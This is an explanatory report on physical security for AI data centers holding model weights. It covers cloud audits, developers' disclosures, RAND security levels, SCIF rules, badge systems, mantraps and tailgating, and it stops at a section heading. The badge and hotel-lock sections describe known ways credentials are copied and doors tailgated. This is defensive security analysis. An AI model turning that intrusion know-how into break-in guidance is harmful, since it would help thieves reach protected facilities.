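At some sites Google is a tenant, and there it runs its own biometric scanners, cameras and metal detectors, independent of the landlord's, according to its 2024 overview. A false record in the landlord's badge system may therefore let an intruder into the building, but not into Google's space. Google cannot easily change features of the building itself, such as the distance between its cage and the nearest guard.

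An AI developer that rents cloud computing has even less control over physical access than a colocation tenant. It does not own the servers or decide who can enter the aisles where they stand, and the provider's technicians repair them. The developer can still encrypt stored weights, limit how they leave the network and put requirements into the contract.

### What the audits test

Cloud providers usually answer questions about their buildings by pointing to outside audits. Three appear most often:

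- SOC 2 is a report in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.
- ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To be certified, an organization has to assess its risks and choose controls to match, and the standard's list of controls includes physical ones.
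- FedRAMP is the US government's program for approving cloud services. Its requirements come from a catalog that NIST maintains, with a group of controls for physical access, such as lists of authorized people, visitor records and the management of keys.

AWS says external auditors check it against more than 2,600 requirements over a year, but does not say how many concern buildings. Depending on the program, the auditors may interview employees about how they dispose of storage devices, watch security footage, observe entrances and hallways, test electronic access controls and examine equipment.

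These checks can find serious failures, such as a badge that still works after its owner has left or a camera that records nothing. A Type II report is better evidence than the operator's word because an outsider has reviewed several months of records.

But nobody on Amazon's list tries to break in. An auditor who observes an entrance learns how guards treat ordinary visitors, not how they would treat a skilled impostor. Testing a badge reader shows whether it rejects an invalid badge, but not how long the door would withstand tools or whether the guards would arrive before it gave way. An auditor might also test a control only a few times, which is far too few to demonstrate a high detection rate.

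The audits also aren't designed around a particular type of attacker, as RAND's security levels are. An auditor compares a company's controls with a list of criteria, so nobody can tell from a SOC 2 report whether a site meets SL2 or SL3. Finding out would require a physical penetration test, in which hired testers try to get into the building, or a timed exercise with the guards.

An AI developer's SOC 2 report may exclude the controls of the cloud company that houses its models, in which case readers also need the cloud company's report. Even with two valid reports, a risk can go unaddressed if each company assumes the other handles it.

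### What AI developers have disclosed

Google develops frontier models and runs its own data centers, so its description of six security layers is also a disclosure by an AI developer, though Google was not writing about model weights. Anthropic and OpenAI do much of their computing in other companies' data centers and have published less about the buildings.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The measures were meant to protect the model's weights from criminals, corporate spies and other non-state attackers. Most of them are digital. For example, an employee who needs access to the weights must get a second person's approval, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights.

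The physical controls in the report are for offices. It describes "layered office security, monitoring, and guest management", along with the secure destruction of storage media. The physical attacks it covers are office break-ins and pressure on employees. At sites run by other companies, Anthropic requires "equivalent security controls" and names nine, including audit logs, protection against insiders and penetration testing, but none of them is expressly physical. The cloud companies may well have strong physical controls, but the report does not document them.

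Anthropic's choice of which attackers to defend against led to a dispute about the cloud companies' staff. Its policy at the time promised protection against corporate espionage teams but excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably not keeping its promise. He wrote that an espionage team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft with a senior executive's support would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines running Claude.

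One Anthropic employee replied that the protections applied in every cloud environment. Another said that Habryka's scenario was out of scope because people with authorized access at a cloud partner count as insiders. Habryka objected that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the broader reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, compared with the 50 to 100 that he and others had assumed. The employee doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorized access to the weights, and guessed that people who could only reach the machines would find it quite difficult to extract the weights.

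Habryka put the chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year at about 6%, and a critic replied that it would be a felony with ruinous consequences. Who counts as an insider also matters beyond this case, because a bribed technician would have some of the same access without any executive's support. Whether that access is enough for a theft depends on controls such as Google's hardened racks and encryption of the accelerators' memory. Neither side offered test results, and Anthropic's staff said they could not discuss individual partners.

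By July 2025, OpenAI had introduced fingerprint scans for access to sensitive labs, cut parts of its infrastructure off from outside networks and restricted projects to the staff assigned to them, according to unnamed people close to the company. Their account appeared in a Financial Times report, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarized. The Decoder added that data centers now had stricter entry rules.

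These articles all draw on the same report, so they do not confirm one another. OpenAI responded only in general terms. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* quotes a spokesperson as saying the company was "investing heavily" in security and privacy, and OpenAI denied that it was reacting to a particular incident. It is reasonable to believe that OpenAI tightened its security in 2025, but the claim that it used fingerprint scans at its labs comes from anonymous sources. The claim about data centers is the vaguest, since it does not specify the new rules or whose buildings they applied to.

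OpenAI's own documents add little detail. OpenAI tells foreign governments that its security framework covers physical infrastructure and that nobody gains access to its models or information systems without its direct approval. Its customer terms promise "industry best practices" and a yearly review by an outside auditor, including a SOC 2 Type II audit. On its security page, OpenAI displays an ISO 27001 certificate and says that its products run on "trusted cloud providers". OpenAI's *Professional services security measures*, updated in June 2026, requires subcontractors that handle its confidential data to maintain physical safeguards. These commitments are binding where they appear in a contract, but they do not describe specific physical measures for fences, doors or racks.

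The company's job advertisements are more concrete. OpenAI's *Data Center Physical Security Regional Lead* lists vehicle controls, physical barriers, secure doors, mantraps and regular security audits among the successful applicant's responsibilities. OpenAI's *Data Center Physical Security Systems Engineer* describes a role setting standards for access control, video and intrusion detection across "diverse infrastructure deployment models", which suggests that OpenAI's sites differ considerably. These advertisements show what the company intends to do, but they are not evidence that any site has or lacks a particular control, such as a mantrap.

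Much of this secrecy is justified, because a floor plan or guard schedule would help an attacker. But a developer could publish other information, such as how often it commissions physical penetration tests, or whether an independent assessor has rated its sites against a named class of attacker.

Without such results, outsiders have to rely on the judgment of people who talk to the companies. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, that a few of the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were still at a much lower level. Thiergart co-leads the task force behind the SL5 draft standard, so she is well placed to know, but she said that none of this was publicly stated. This is one expert's estimate from well over a year ago, and it covers security as a whole. A lab at SL2 overall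 could keep its weights in a very well-guarded building and still lose them elsewhere. Thiergart mentioned that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, although she expected the practice to decline.

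## Rules for classified facilities and the standards proposed for AI

The United States allows its most closely held intelligence, called Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), to be stored, discussed and processed only in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF). Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) and its technical standards specify how to build one. The strictest proposals for AI data centers borrow heavily from these rules.

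### Building a SCIF and getting it approved

A SCIF can be one room, a group of rooms or a whole installation. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues summarize the main construction rules and apply them to AI facilities. The walls, floor and ceiling must form one continuous barrier. A wall that stopped at a suspended ceiling would fail because someone could climb over it. Builders must also secure every opening where pipes, cables and air ducts cross the barrier. The draft prohibits windows unless a safety code requires them, in which case they must not open and must be shielded against radio signals and people looking in.

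Builders must also insulate the barrier against sound, to either Sound Group 3 or the stricter Sound Group 4, so that a listener outside cannot follow a normal conversation.

Electronic equipment gives off weak radio signals and causes small fluctuations in its power supply. A skilled eavesdropper can sometimes use these to work out what a machine is processing. TEMPEST is the US government's name for protection against this. It includes radio shielding around the room and equipment that removes telltale patterns from the power line. The draft also bans wireless devices inside.

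In a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), sensors cover every entrance, motion detectors cover the interior, and the rules limit how long guards may take to respond. Fences, guarded entrances and controlled corridors around the SCIF provide "security in depth", which raises the chance of detecting intruders before they reach its wall.

A room becomes a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) only when the government accredits it, even if it already meets every specification. An accrediting official reviews the plans before construction, inspects the finished space and decides whether it may hold such information, and can later withdraw approval. Commercial data centers have no equivalent requirement. An auditor can report weaknesses in a cloud company's doors, but the company does not need the auditor's permission to switch on its servers.

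### Security areas at a nuclear weapons laboratory

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico designs nuclear weapons, so it must protect both secrets and material that a thief could carry away. *LANL Engineering Standards Manual STD-342-100 Chapter 9, Security* (2026) contains its current rules for new and modified buildings and lists nine kinds of security area, from the least to the most strictly protected. Special nuclear material means plutonium and certain kinds of uranium, and Category I is the most sensitive category.

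| Area | What it is for |
|---|---|
| General Access Area | Places open to the public in business hours and locked at other times |
| Property Protection Area | Employees, buildings and government property |
| Limited Area | Classified matter and Category III nuclear material |
| Special Access Limited Area | Functions such as secure communications centers |
| Vault or vault-type room | Classified matter that needs limited access and security in depth |
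| SCIF | SCI |
| Special Access Program Facility | Secret programs with stricter rules than their classification level normally requires |
| Protected Area | Category II nuclear material, or a buffer around a Material Access Area |
| Material Access Area | Category I nuclear material |

Stricter areas can lie inside less strict ones, but a site does not need every level in between. The two strictest areas protect nuclear material. Private vehicles may enter a Protected Area only with written permission, and no vehicle of any kind may enter a Material Access Area.

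An AI data hall has something in common with both groups. Model weights are information, like the contents of a SCIF, but they are stored on equipment that a thief can carry away and a saboteur can destroy.

Los Alamos protects smaller amounts of Category II nuclear material as Category I if someone could combine them into a Category I quantity, a rule the laboratory calls "rollup". An operator that splits a model's weights among many drives faces a similar problem. Each drive may hold too little to be useful, but a cabinet full of them needs stronger protection. In its 2024 study, RAND warns that for some model designs, even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities.

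Designers at Los Alamos start from the Design Basis Threat, the Department of Energy's official description of the attackers a site must withstand. They use it with an assessment of the particular building to choose suitable protection. RAND's attacker classes serve a similar purpose, but the laboratory has to follow the department's orders, while an AI company can decide which attackers to defend against or not specify any.

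The laboratory also has legal powers that a company cannot get by building the same fence. Its signs warn that trespassing in an enclosed area is punishable under federal law by up to a year in prison and a $100,000 fine, and some warn that guards may use deadly force.

### RAND's physical measures, level by level

The main physical measures on RAND's lists for the five security levels are:

| Level | What it adds |
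|---|---|
| SL1 | Keep the weights mainly in ordinary cloud data centers, which have guards |
| SL2 | Keep the weights only on servers, in guarded data centers that admit only authorized people; restrict and log visits |
| SL3 | Put two locked entryways or staffed checkpoints on every path from public space; sweep for intruders (for example hourly) and for unauthorized devices (for example monthly); hire testers to try to get in |
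| SL4 | Separate the machines physically from everything else; guard every route with both people and electronic systems; record every entry on paper and electronically; ban digital devices nearby |
| SL5 | Post several armed guards at all times; let nobody work alone with the system; inspect every device closely (for example weekly); match the protection required for top-secret SCI |

A standard cloud data center satisfies SL2. At SL3, the AI company or a high-end security firm must run physical security, so a tenant in a colocation facility cannot rely on the landlord's guards. SL3 also prohibits the company from keeping weights on machines that it shares with other customers.

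The SL3 rule about two barriers is easy to check, but it does not measure how long the barriers delay an intruder or how well they are monitored. In the worked example's hypothetical data center, the path through the loading door meets the rule because it passes two locked doors. The probability of interrupting an intruder on that path is still only 0.65, because the sensor on the loading door is poor.

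Sweeps for intruders also have limited value against a quick break-in. The intruder in that example needs 270 seconds to get from the hall door to the rack and finish the work there. A guard who looks into the hall once an hour has a 7.5% chance (270 ÷ 3,600) of doing so during that time. Sweeps are more useful against someone who hides in the building until the staff have left.

If intruders plant devices at random times and every search finds all of them, a device stays in place for an average of about 15 days with monthly sweeps and three and a half days with weekly inspections. Real searches miss some devices, so these figures are the best case.

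At SL4, the physical separation can surround a single machine or a whole data center. The machines that hold the weights need at least a room of their own, out of sight of any window and away from thin walls shared with untrusted people, but not yet the full shielding of a SCIF. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet these requirements, though a specialized one might. To guard against corrupt employees working together, even two people must not be able to reach the machines without further approval.

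SL4 also bars third parties from the protected machines. This would exclude the vendor technicians who install and repair equipment at most data centers. The operator would have to train its own staff for that work, or remove anything sensitive from broken machines before moving them out.

RAND suggests inspecting every device weekly for SL5, which would take a lot of labor in a large hall. Inspectors look for drill holes, replaced cables and hidden bugs. A hall with 32,000 accelerators, eight to a server, has 4,000 servers. If each server takes 15 minutes to inspect, one round takes 1,000 hours, or the full working week of 25 people. Since nobody may work alone, the operator needs 50 inspectors. The 15 minutes is an assumption, but at any realistic figure many more people would need regular access to the machines, which adds to the insider risk.

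RAND also asks for independent layers of security across the whole system, both digital and physical, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer has to hold even if all the others fail, so two doors that check badges against the same database would not count as two layers. Nobody has published a demonstration that a working AI site has eight such layers.

RAND says an SL3 security team should have at least two dozen members or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger, and an SL4 team should have about 100. These figures cover all security work, not only physical security. At SL5 the operator also has to accept lost computing time, because staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix a fault, even if the system is down.

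### Red Zones and Black Zones

RAND's SL5 list refers readers to the SCIF specifications for some details, while Thiergart and colleagues base their draft on those specifications. They divide a site into Red Zones, where protected information may be present, and Black Zones, which have no network path to that information. Both can be in the same building. A Red Zone must meet the construction rules for a SCIF, with mantraps at its entrances and cleared staff working in pairs.

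The draft requires any system that can reach protected information over the network to be in a Red Zone. It gives San Francisco as an example of a remote office on the protected network, so researchers there would have to work in SCIF-like rooms even if the weights never left a data center in another state. For a company used to open-plan offices and laptops, this could disrupt daily work more than anything the draft requires of the data hall.

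Within the Red Zones, the draft sets aside Weight Enclaves for the systems that work directly with the weights. Each enclave must fit in one facility. Its racks need shielded enclosures, which add a second layer of shielding to the room's own. Cables carrying its traffic out of the Red Zone need hardened conduits and alarms.

Operators need only the parts of ICD 705 that fit the threats they guard against, but Thiergart and colleagues add that SL5 may require an updated ICD 705 and separate overlays for AI data centers and AI SCIFs. An overlay is a supplement that adapts an existing standard by stating only what changes.

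The task force has since begun work on such an overlay. At a July 2026 workshop (agenda in NIST 2026), task force member Luis Cosio presented "AI705", an overlay on ICD 705 for secure work areas and for protection against stray signals from AI data centers.

The draft's largest departure from ICD 705 is that the company's own chief security officer or site security manager grants approval, instead of the government's accrediting official. RAND does not require government accreditation at SL5 either. A security chief knows the site well and can approve changes quickly, which is useful where equipment changes all the time. But the chief's employer loses money each week that a new hall stands idle, so there will be pressure to approve it.

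Some of RAND's other measures would reduce this conflict of interest. At SL4, the security team can veto decisions that endanger security, even commercially important ones, and outside testers with experience of foreign intelligence services try to defeat the defenses. The security chief's approval would be more credible if the company had to give the testers' results to an outside party, such as a customer or regulator. Government accreditation would be more independent still, but it would require officials with the legal authority and staff to inspect private AI sites.

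### What AI companies have to follow

The documents proposed for AI are voluntary. RAND describes its 2024 lists as a way to match security measures to results, and says they are not a standard. Its 2026 document on SL3, which RAND's Jair Aguirre presented at the July workshop before its publication, is written as a standard, but RAND cannot compel anyone to adopt it. The SL5 draft is also voluntary. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the aim as giving US AI developers the option to put SL5 into effect within three to six months of deciding to do so.

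The July 2026 draft from NIST, the US standards agency, sets no rules for fences, doors or guards. It covers only the computing environment, and NIST leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems and the staff to a related project. The draft divides an AI data center into four zones by computer function: computing, data storage, access and management. The "access zone" is where users and outside data connect to the system, not a guarded entrance.

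NIST accepted comments on the draft until September 25, 2026. Rules for buildings may follow. The July workshop included a session on construction and physical security, and Bennett Tomlinson of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who co-wrote the draft, spoke there about a framework for an AI data center security standard.

Companies can use older standards in the meantime, but those standards have gaps. The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used standards, including SOC 2, ISO 27001 and NIST's main catalog of controls, with the needs of a data center that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. It found that the standards were not designed for AI training, although many of their controls still apply. On physical security, it found that data center standards rarely call for enough protection against stray signals unless the site handles classified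 information.

The foundation proposes an overlay on NIST's catalog, starting from the controls for high-impact systems. The SL5 draft uses the same catalog and method. An overlay would let companies keep the controls they already have and add what AI requires. It would not by itself solve the enforcement problem, because an overlay on a voluntary standard is also voluntary.

Customers and governments can make such rules binding without waiting for an AI company to volunteer. Customers can write them into contracts. For example, an AI developer could require its landlord to meet SL3, and a government agency could require the same of the developer. Governments can set a minimum for the whole industry. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends recognizing AI data centers as the 17th critical infrastructure sector and establishing federal baselines for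 their cyber and physical security.

### Whether SCIF rules suit a data hall

SCIF rules are designed for places where people read, talk and lock papers away. Many of them also suit a data hall, because a gap in the wall or an unmonitored door is dangerous whether the room contains filing cabinets or servers. But the rules are harder to apply to an AI hall, which uses far more power, produces correspondingly more heat and needs constant repair.

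An ordinary SCIF needs enough air for a few people and their computers. An AI hall with a thousand racks drawing 100 kilowatts each uses 100 megawatts, almost all of which turns into heat. Its large power cables and extensive cooling pipes must cross the barrier without creating gaps that could admit a person or leak a signal. This is easier to design into a new building than to add to an old one. An operator can also put pumps, transformers and other heavy equipment in a Black Zone, so that mainly pipes and cables cross the wall and fewer maintenance workers need to enter.

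Repairs are harder to move outside the data hall. NIST describes hardware failures at large AI data centers as daily and sometimes hourly, and warns that a single failed machine can halt a training run that takes weeks. At one repair an hour, staff would enter the hall 168 times a week. Each time, they may bring in a new part and take out an old one, and someone has to check both. If staff made repairs once a day, they would enter only seven times a week, but broken machines would stand idle for up to 24 hours.

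The soundproofing rules are more useful in offices than in data halls. Research ideas can leak through conversations, as RAND points out, but model weights cannot. An operator could therefore fully soundproof the rooms where researchers meet and use less insulation around the servers, as long as staff do not discuss research in the data hall.

Radio shielding may be worthwhile even though model weights are too large to leak quickly through stray signals. At 100 bits per second, an eavesdropper would need about 2,500 years to collect one terabyte of weights. RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief could use a copy at least ten times smaller, but even a tenth would take 250 years. A 256-bit encryption key, however, would leak in less than three seconds, and anyone who also had the encrypted weights, perhaps from a stolen drive, could then read them. The shielding therefore matters most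 around the equipment that handles keys. An operator would have to test whether an eavesdropper could recover a key from a hall full of noisy machines, because that depends on the hardware and the distance.

An operator can design a data center around strict rules instead of adapting SCIF rules to an ordinary AI data center. RAND's secure inference data center, the SL5 design for running trained models, takes this approach. RAND divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which physically allow data to flow in only one direction. Engineers leave out every feature the site does not need and use mathematical proofs to check the most important components.

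Because the design restricts physical access, it suits running models better than training them. If one server fails, the others can usually keep answering requests, so the operator can install spare machines and repair the broken ones in batches. But a training run may stop until someone fixes the fault. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The developer still has to protect the weights during training, before they reach the secure site.

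Operators have to make some of these choices before they know which level of security they will need. IAPS finds that companies are building AI data centers at an unprecedented rate and that these sites are not on track to resist advanced state attackers. An operator can hire guards or change access rules in a few months, but continuous walls, shielding and protected pipe openings have to be in the building plans. Thiergart and colleagues therefore list construction among the measures that companies must begin years ahead. A developer that wants to be able to switch to SL5 within six months has to pay for much of the construction now, even if it never switches.

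## Badges, mantraps and tailgating

Most data centers control their doors with an electronic badge system. An intruder can defeat it by copying or borrowing a badge, or by tailgating, which means walking in behind someone who has just used one. Better badges prevent copying, but stopping tailgaters requires doors that admit only one person at a time.

### From badge to lock

Two government guides describe the usual equipment. One is the NRC's *Access Control Systems*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2011 for the sites it licenses. The other is NPSA's *User Guide on Automatic Access Control Systems* (2024), from the UK's National Protective Security Authority. When a technician badges in at a data hall door, the process usually runs like this:

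1. The badge sends the reader an identifying number or, in better systems, proves that it is genuine. Contactless badges usually work within about six inches.
2. The reader passes the result along a cable to the controller, a small computer that manages one or more doors.
3. The controller checks the permission database, which lists who may open each door and when.
4. If the door requires a second factor, such as a PIN or a biometric check, the controller waits for it.
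5. The controller releases the lock. A sensor shows whether the door opens and closes again, or whether someone is forcing it.
6. The system logs the badge, the door, the time and the decision.

Only the reader has to be on the outer side of the door. NPSA advises putting the controller and its power supply inside the protected area, and running the whole system on its own network wherever possible. The database may be on a central computer or in the controllers. Local copies keep the doors working during a network fault, but a canceled badge may still open a door if its controller's copy is out of date.

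NPSA recommends dividing the work to limit who could add a false record to the database. One person enrolls staff and issues passes, guards handle alarms, and engineers may access the database only under an administrator's direct supervision. No account should have unrestricted access. Administrators still have wide powers, so it makes sense to send a copy of the log to a computer they cannot alter.

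A badge reader's log records which badge opened the door, but not who was holding it. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Engineering Standards Manual* (2026) therefore treats a system that needs only a badge swipe as a means of accountability, "not an accredited security system". The laboratory's main system also requires a PIN, a hand scan or both.

### Why some badges can be copied

The simplest badges send the same number to the card reader every time. Anyone who learns that number can put it on another card, which the reader cannot distinguish from the original. Using a longer number makes guessing harder but does not make copying any harder.

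A better badge contains a secret key, K, that never leaves its chip. The reader sends the badge a fresh random number, c, called a challenge. The badge calculates a response from the two:

r = f(K, c)

The system calculates the expected response and opens the door only if the response it receives matches. Designers choose f so that nobody can feasibly work out K from recorded challenges and responses. Replaying a recorded response also fails, because the next challenge will be different. If challenges are 128 bits long, an eavesdropper who has recorded a million exchanges has about a 3 in 10^33 chance of already having the next answer.

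The exchange between badge and reader proves that the right badge took part, but not that it was at the door, because radio equipment could relay messages from a badge elsewhere. Badge readers can limit such relaying by accepting only very fast replies, and requiring a second factor also helps.

The NRC describes the Wiegand card, from the early 1970s, as difficult to counterfeit because the manufacturer embeds special wires in the plastic. As the card passes through the reader, the wires generate a binary number, which the reader sends to the controller. The embedded wires do not protect the number as it travels along the cable.

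The same problem can undermine a modern badge if the reader uses Wiegand wiring, an interface that grew out of these cards. It sends the number unencrypted and in one direction only, so the controller can't check that the message came from the reader. The newer Open Supervised Device Protocol can encrypt messages and let the reader and controller authenticate each other, but only if the installer enables these features. The controller should also check the badge's response itself, so that the reader on the outer wall holds no secret keys.

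Los Alamos also protects the cable itself, running it through conduit from controller to reader without splices. NPSA advises particular care with cables and junction boxes near the door, and says staff should always investigate tamper alarms. Because the wiring is hidden in the walls, an operator may have to inspect it to find out which doors still use the old kind.

Encrypted cards have also failed. In 2011, researchers recovered secret keys from an early version of the widely used DESFire card by measuring signals that the chip gave off while computing. Later versions have better protection. But if every badge at a site contains the same key, extracting it from one badge exposes all the others, even if the card is otherwise secure. Giving each badge its own key avoids this problem.

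### Hotel locks and the slowness of repairs

The best-documented failures of electronic locks come from hotels. RAND's list of attack routes includes three cases.

In the first, researchers at the security firm F-Secure found a flaw in the lock maker Assa Abloy's Vision system that let them copy hotel master keys, so the most powerful credential in the building was no longer unique. RAND does not say how many hotels were exposed or how long repairs took. A data center can reduce this risk by not having a master badge, or by requiring a second factor wherever one is accepted.

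The second case involved a flaw in the electronics of Onity's hotel locks. RAND reports that an attacker used it to get into dozens of rooms. Every affected lock needed new hardware, and for months Onity refused to pay for the circuit boards. Many hotel locks may still be vulnerable, according to RAND. A buyer can avoid such a dispute by specifying in the contract who pays for security repairs and how quickly the vendor must make them.

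RAND does not name the third case, but its description matches Unsaflok, a set of flaws in the Saflok locks of the Swiss company Dormakaba. *Unsaflok* (Wouters, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker with forged cards could open any room in a hotel. The flaws affected more than three million doors at over 13,000 properties in 131 countries. An account quoted in *Security Vulnerability in Saflok’s RFID-Based Keycard Locks* (Schneier, 2024) attributes the flaws to both Dormakaba's own encryption and the older card technology underneath it, MIFARE Classic.

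Part of the protection depended on the secrecy of a formula that Dormakaba used to generate some of the keys on each card. Several people had worked out the formula over the years. Knowing it was enough to copy an existing card, but not to create a card for any door they chose. A sounder design uses a published formula that experts have tested and keeps only the keys secret, since an operator can replace a leaked key more easily than a leaked formula.

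The researchers reported the flaws to Dormakaba in September 2022, and the first hotels upgraded 14 months later. By March 2024, only 36% of the locks had been updated or replaced, according to ASIS International's *Security Vulnerability Allows Attackers Unlock Hotel Rooms*, which left at least 1.9 million doors without a fix. Each hotel had to update or replace its locks, reissue every keycard, and upgrade its front-desk software and card encoders. Some also had to change connected systems such as elevators and parking garages.

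Wouters and colleagues knew of no real attack that used the flaws, but they could not rule one out. Dormakaba had sold Saflok locks since 1988, and the flaws could cause a lock's records to show the wrong card or employee.

Such a flaw is less dangerous in a data center than in a hotel. Hotel locks often work without a network connection, so they have to rely on the data stored on the card. A data center's controllers can check a central list, cancel a badge within seconds and raise an alarm. But the operator would still have to reissue every badge and perhaps replace every reader, and a tenant in a shared building would have to wait for the landlord. In the meantime, the operator could require a PIN at the affected doors or post guards there.

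### One person per credential

Even a badge that cannot be forged does not stop a second person from following its holder through the door. In a mantrap, a technician badges in at the outer door, steps into a small space and waits for that door to close and lock. Sensors check that only one person is inside. The technician then passes a second check, often a PIN or a biometric scan, and the inner door opens. An interlock prevents both doors from being open at once during normal use. If the sensors detect a second person, the inner door stays locked and the system alerts a guard.

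Some mantraps weigh the occupant, while others use overhead sensors that pick out heads and shoulders. Either kind can miss a tailgater or stop someone who is alone. A scale with a single upper limit can't rule out both errors, because two 50-kilogram people weigh less than one 90-kilogram person carrying a 20-kilogram server. Comparing the reading with the badge holder's recorded weight works better, but the server will still set off the alarm. If equipment enters by a separate guarded route, the operator can set the scale to a narrow tolerance.

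Guards stop taking alarms seriously when too many are false. At 600 passages a day, a 2% false alarm rate produces 12 false alarms a day, while 0.2% produces about one. NPSA warns that operators who regularly see the same alerts get used to ignoring them.

To show with 95% confidence that a mantrap catches at least 99% of tailgaters, a tester needs 299 attempts in a row without a miss. NPSA recommends applying every relevant test to every door, because installers often have to program each one individually.

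*A guide to specifying two door entry control portals*, a 1991 conference paper on nuclear facilities, said these systems could "virtually guarantee" correct identification and needed no guard unless an alarm sounded. That claim concerns identifying the user, which is a separate task from counting people. The NRC is more cautious and describes a typical entrance as having a person at the last checkpoint who can refuse entry and call for help.

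Mantraps are also slow. Assuming each passage takes 15 seconds, one mantrap handles 240 people an hour. When a shift of 60 people arrives together, the last person waits almost 15 minutes, and if the outgoing shift uses the same mantrap, clearing both takes half an hour. A second mantrap halves the delay. The choice of card has a smaller effect, though the NRC notes that cards users must insert and withdraw are slower than contactless ones. Queues are also a security problem because they give staff a reason to prop open another door.

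### Anti-passback

A mantrap prevents two people from entering on a single badge swipe, but it cannot stop someone from entering and then passing their badge back to a friend outside. Anti-passback prevents this by rejecting the badge for another entry until it has registered an exit. NPSA therefore recommends combining the two controls.

Anti-passback can also expose a copied badge. If the real owner is already inside, the copy will not open the door, and the failed attempt gives guards a reason to investigate. If an intruder uses the copy first, the system refuses the real owner instead. Guards should treat that refusal as a possible intrusion, even though the owner will usually just have forgotten to badge out.

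*UFC 4-021-02NF* describes anti-passback as a standard feature of commercial systems that is typically disabled. Inconvenience is a likely reason, because anyone who leaves without badging out may not be able to get back in. The guide also mentions that anti-passback helps with safety because the operator knows who is in the area and how long they have been there.

### The SL5 draft's rule

A draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires mantraps at all entry and exit points of a Red Zone, with interlocked doors, multi-factor authentication and sensors to detect tailgating. This is much stricter than the underlying control in NIST's catalog, which lets each organization decide where to put mantraps. The requirement also covers remote offices on the protected network.

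The control does not set a maximum error rate or mention anti-passback. An operator could install mantraps at every door, leave the sensors poorly adjusted and still appear to comply. A rule that also required a tested detection rate would make this harder.

Freight is another difficulty. A server rack does not fit in a one-person booth, and sensors distinguish people from equipment less reliably in a larger vestibule. A guard may have to count the people and watch the doors there, which the NIST control allows.

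The draft also requires two authorized people to be present in a Red Zone at all times, but a mantrap admits people one at a time, so the first person through is alone until the second follows. An empty, monitored anteroom between the mantrap and the servers would solve this, as would a mantrap that can verify and admit two people together.

### Getting out in a fire

People must be able to leave a burning building even if the badge system has failed. NPSA says that any required means of escape should not rely on the access control system. A fail-safe lock unlocks when it loses power, whereas a fail-secure lock stays locked. An operator can fit a fail-secure lock with a mechanical handle on the inside, so that the door stays locked to outsiders but anyone inside can leave.

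A mantrap can hold someone between two locked doors, so it must have an emergency release that works without power. People in the hall may also need a separate emergency exit. A thief could leave by that exit, so it should have its own alarm and camera. The alarm will not delay the thief, but it will alert the guards immediately.

After an evacuation, the anti-passback record will still show everyone as inside, since nobody stopped to badge out. NPSA advises operators to plan how to reset it. Staff should then re-enter one at a time with their badges, or an outsider could walk in with the returning crowd. Guards also need to watch the sensitive doors during the evacuation, in case someone set off the fire alarm to open them.

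### How often tailgating works

The clearest figures come from airports. Between December 1998 and April 1999, investigators from the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) tried to enter secure areas without authorization and succeeded in 117 of 173 attempts (68%), according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Investigators Breeze Through Gaping Security Holes at Airports*. They got in 71 of the 75 times they tried following employees through doors. Vehicle gates were the hardest way in.

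Investigators succeeded in 95% of their attempts to follow employees. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 87% to 98%. But the investigators tested only eight airports, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Security lapses* (1999), and attempts at the same airport probably had similar results, so the real uncertainty is greater.

DOT OIG's *Airport Access Control* (1999) attributes weaknesses in access control to airport operators, airlines, employees and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose own policies contributed. The investigators boarded aircraft, and DOT OIG later testified that most of those boardings would not have happened if employees had taken steps such as making sure doors closed behind them.

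In the FAA's own tests at ten airports in December 1999 and January 2000, testers got in unchallenged 40% of the time. DOT OIG took the lower figure as evidence that continuous oversight improves compliance. That is plausible, but the two groups of testers may have used different methods, so the improvement could be smaller or larger than it looks.

Airports have long struggled to control access to restricted areas. GAO's *Security at Airports*, testimony from the late 1980s by Congress's audit office, reports that its staff reached aircraft and other restricted areas at most of the airports they visited, and that employees who saw them did not challenge them. *Covert Testing of Access Controls to Airport Secure Areas* (2019), from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG), again found vulnerabilities at various access points.

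A data hall has fewer entrances than an airport and fewer people who belong there, so a stranger should stand out more. The 95% figure is more than 25 years old and is not an estimate for any AI site. Companies that sell security tests give a similar impression but no comparable numbers. For example, a penetration tester writing for IBM calls tailgating "extremely successful" because people are polite and find it awkward to challenge a stranger.

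Tailgating through even one door can make guards much less likely to interrupt an intruder. In the worked example of the hypothetical data center, suppose an outsider climbs the fence and then follows an employee through the building door. The door causes no delay, and its sensor registers a normal visit. An alarm at the fence now leaves the guards exactly the 300 seconds they need, so the probability of interruption falls from 0.90 to at most 0.5. If the outsider also follows someone through the hall door, only 210 seconds remain and the probability is zero.

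### Training people to challenge strangers

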